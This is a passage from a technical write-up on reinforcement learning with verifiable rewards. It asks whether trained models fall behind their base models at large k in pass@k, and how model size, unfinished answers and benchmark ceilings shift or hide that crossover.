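SimpleRL-Zoo also includes a model trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which leads its base by 26.2 points at k = 1 and by 38.1 points at k = 128. Taken at face value, this would mean that the crossover is far beyond k = 128 for the smallest model but around k = 30 for the larger ones.

The cause is that Qwen2.5-1.5B fails to finish 78% of its answers within 8k tokens, while the trained model fails to finish only 2%. When Yang sampled the base model again with a 32k-token limit, it still failed to finish 77% of its answers, and its pass@1 stayed at 4.3%. The base model usually doesn't stop at all, so RLVR mainly had to train it to end its answers.

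The slope-and-shift fit is consistent with this explanation. The slope is 1.00 and the shift is 3.22, which would raise a success rate of 1% to about 20% and make the trained model no worse at any difficulty. The effect of training also varies far less among equally hard problems than at the larger sizes, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An improvement that applies to nearly every problem, such as learning to stop, would produce this pattern.

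The missing crossover doesn't depend on the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe. Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B with a different recipe, scored 42.1 points higher than that base at k = 1 and still 29.4 points higher at k = 128.

Small size doesn't prevent a crossover either. Yang's own GRPO runs did fall behind their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has the same number of parameters but finishes its answers much more reliably. On the 1,000 problems used for the size series, the base model overtook two of these runs at an estimated k = 117 and k = 150.

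Comparing those two values with the SimpleRL-Zoo result for Qwen2.5-7B would suggest that the crossover moves inward as model size increases, but the runs differ in more than size. The 1.5B runs used a base model pretrained for mathematics, only 100 updates and a 3k-token limit, and any of these could explain the difference. Results from models that reason at length suggest the opposite trend.

### Long-reasoning models at two sizes

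Yang also tested two RLVR models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B. Both are built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is from the same family as the smaller base model used for DeepScaleR and ProRL. The table compares all four on the same 1,060 competition problems at the 32k-token limit. The numbers of newly solved problems below are calculated from the number of locked problems and D(128).

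| | DeepScaleR-1.5B | ProRL-1.5B | AceReason-7B | Skywork-OR1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base pass@1 | 60% | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| D(1), points | +7.6 | +11.4 | +5.3 | +3.7 |
| D(128), points | −2.0 | −2.1 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Estimated crossover | k = 22 | k = 25 | none up to 128 | k = 15 |
| Interval for the first loss | 11 to 61 | 12 to 63 | 34 or more | 6 or more |
| Newly solved problems | 12 | 11 | 22 | 21 |
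| Locked problems | 33 | 33 | 14 | 22 |
| Trained answers cut off | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| Base answers cut off | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The evidence supports a crossover for both 1.5B models, but it doesn't support a loss to the base model for either 7B model. This could mean that a larger base model moves the crossover to larger k or removes it, though one of the 7B models supports that interpretation better than the other.

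AceReason-7B provides the better evidence. Its band stays above zero up to k = 33, and its estimated lead never disappears. The interval for its first loss still overlaps with those of the 1.5B models, so the crossover positions alone don't establish a difference. The difference is clearer at k = 128, where AceReason leads its base by 8 problems and DeepScaleR trails its own by 21, a gap of 2.7 points. The standard error of that gap is about 0.9 points if the two comparisons are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

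Skywork-OR1-7B has an estimated crossover at k = 15, earlier than either 1.5B model. Its curve then stays close to the base model's, trailing by only one problem at k = 128. The loss is unsupported because it is so small, so we can infer little from this about where the curves cross. Skywork also hits the token limit more often than its base model, so a higher limit could raise its curve and remove the crossing.

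Even the AceReason result can't be attributed to size, because no recipe was used at both sizes. The four models differ in training problems, training length and version of the RL algorithm. Any feature of the AceReason recipe might have prevented the loss, and might also have done so at 1.5 billion parameters.

The test set may also overlap with the 7B models' training data. Yang kept DeepScaleR's training problems out of the test set, but the 7B models were trained on other collections. If those collections contained some of the test problems, the 7B models would have an advantage at large k.

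The 7B base model also leaves less room for improvement. It fails on 26% of attempts, compared with 40% for the 1.5B base model. DeepScaleR's gain of 7.6 points is about 19% of the 1.5B model's failure rate, and AceReason's gain of 5.3 points is about 20% of the 7B model's. By this measure, the two runs improved their base models about equally at k = 1.

Results at 14 billion parameters don't show a simple size effect either. Yue and colleagues tested DeepCoder-14B, an RLVR model for programming built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with a limit of 32k tokens. They report that the base model overtakes it at large k on LiveCodeBench, as in mathematics. But the 14B model in the AceReason-Nemotron paper stayed ahead of its base on programming problems at every reported k. Both results could hold if DeepCoder's crossover is beyond k = 64, where the AceReason curves end. Differences between the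 training recipes could also explain the discrepancy.

### How a ceiling moves or hides the crossover

A benchmark has a ceiling because pass@k can't exceed 100%. A stronger base model solves more of the problems almost every time, and those problems contribute nothing to D(k). The crossover then depends on the few problems that remain, so it can move even if RLVR has the same effect on every base model.

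A hypothetical benchmark has 100 problems. The base model solves the easy ones in every attempt, the medium ones in 10% of attempts and the hard ones in 2%. RLVR doesn't change the success rate on easy problems, but raises it to 50% on medium ones and lowers it to zero on hard ones. The table applies these success rates to a small base model and three possible larger ones.

| Base model | Easy | Medium | Hard | D(1), points | k* | D(128), points |
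|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 36 | 4 | +14.3 | 29 | −3.7 |
| Larger: A | 84 | 12 | 4 | +4.7 | 21 | −3.7 |
| Larger: B | 87 | 12 | 1 | +4.8 | 31 | −0.9 |
| Larger: C | 88 | 12 | 0 | +4.8 | none | 0.0 |

Base model A has mastered 24 of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. This leaves RLVR less to improve but just as much to lose, so the crossover drops from k = 29 to k = 21. Base model B has also mastered three of the four hard problems, and its crossover is at k = 31, slightly above the original 29. Base model C has no hard problems left, and both curves rise to 100% without crossing.

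The rule is the same in every row and only the starting success rates differ, but a researcher who saw only D(k) might wrongly conclude that RLVR does less damage to larger models in cases B and C. Case B would also be difficult to tell from case C in practice, because case B's whole loss comes from one problem in a hundred.

MATH-500 is close to this limit. In Yue and colleagues' training experiments, the base Qwen2.5-7B left only 19 of the 500 problems unsolved at k = 256, so no trained model could have beaten it by more than 3.8 points. The 14B and 32B models probably leave even fewer unsolved. Half of the problems in Yang's size series come from MATH-500, so a size effect on harder problems could be partly hidden in that series.

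The loss varies greatly between benchmarks for the same model. The SimpleRL-Zoo 32B model trailed its base by about 9 points at k = 128 on Minerva in Yue and colleagues' evaluation, and by 2.1 points on Yang's 1,000 problems. The ceiling on MATH-500 may explain part of this difference, though the two evaluations also used different token limits. Whatever the cause, the difference is much larger than any between model sizes in Yang's series.

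Harder benchmarks avoid the ceiling but are often small. On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues list 23 of the 30 problems as solvable for Qwen2.5-7B, and 19 of those 23 as solvable for its SimpleRL-Zoo version. The base model has room to improve, but the two models differ by only four problems.

One remedy is to match problems by difficulty, choosing a different set for each base model so that every set has the same mix of base success rates. In the invented example, sets with equal proportions of easy, medium and hard problems would give k* = 29 for the small model and for larger models A and B. None of the example's problems are hard for model C, so the evaluator would have to find new ones that are.

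Matching needs two separate batches of answers from the base model, one to select problems and one to compute pass@k, to avoid selection bias. If an evaluator selects problems that the base model solved once in 128 attempts and reuses those answers to compute pass@k, lucky successes on problems the base model would usually fail inflate its score and make the trained model look worse at large k.

### The largest models

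In their NeurIPS slides, Yue and colleagues extend their claim beyond the published 7B to 32B series, saying they consistently found that the trained model doesn't surpass its base at large k in models of up to 72B parameters. They also describe a preliminary experiment on the June 2025 version of Mistral AI's reasoning model Magistral-Medium, which they chose because it was trained purely by RLVR and came close to the best models of the time. They report that their conclusion "currently holds for highly capable, near-frontier reasoning models".

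This is evidence that the base model can still catch up at a much larger scale, but it doesn't show that the crossover is in the same place. A trained model that fails to surpass its base at large k might have fallen behind after 30 attempts or after 500, or the two curves might have met near a ceiling without crossing, as in case C. To tell whether the crossover moves with model size, an evaluator would need the crossover and its interval for Magistral-Medium and for smaller models trained with the same recipe.

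The slides list larger models, along with more training data and more varied environments, as possible ways past the limits of current RLVR, on the grounds that larger models generalise reasoning patterns better. If this is right, a correct solution to one problem should help a larger model more with others, and the trained model might gain more from scale than its base does. Neither size series separates this effect from that of a stronger starting point, and *Ring-Zero*, the trillion-parameter run discussed earlier, has no smaller counterpart trained in the same way.

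Magistral-Medium is the closest of these cases to a frontier comparison, but Yue and colleagues call it near-frontier, and it dates from June 2025. Testing a current frontier model would require many samples from both the finished model and the exact checkpoint where RLVR started. Outside researchers can do this only if the developer gives them access to both. If they compared the finished model with an earlier release instead, they couldn't separate the effect of RLVR from that of any other training in between.

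Yang's controlled runs come closest to isolating the effect of RLVR, but they are limited to 1.5 billion parameters. Yang names larger base models and longer training as the next step. Repeating these runs at 7 and 32 billion parameters, with pass@k measured for k into the thousands and problems matched by difficulty, would separate the effect of model size from the training recipe and ceiling effects.
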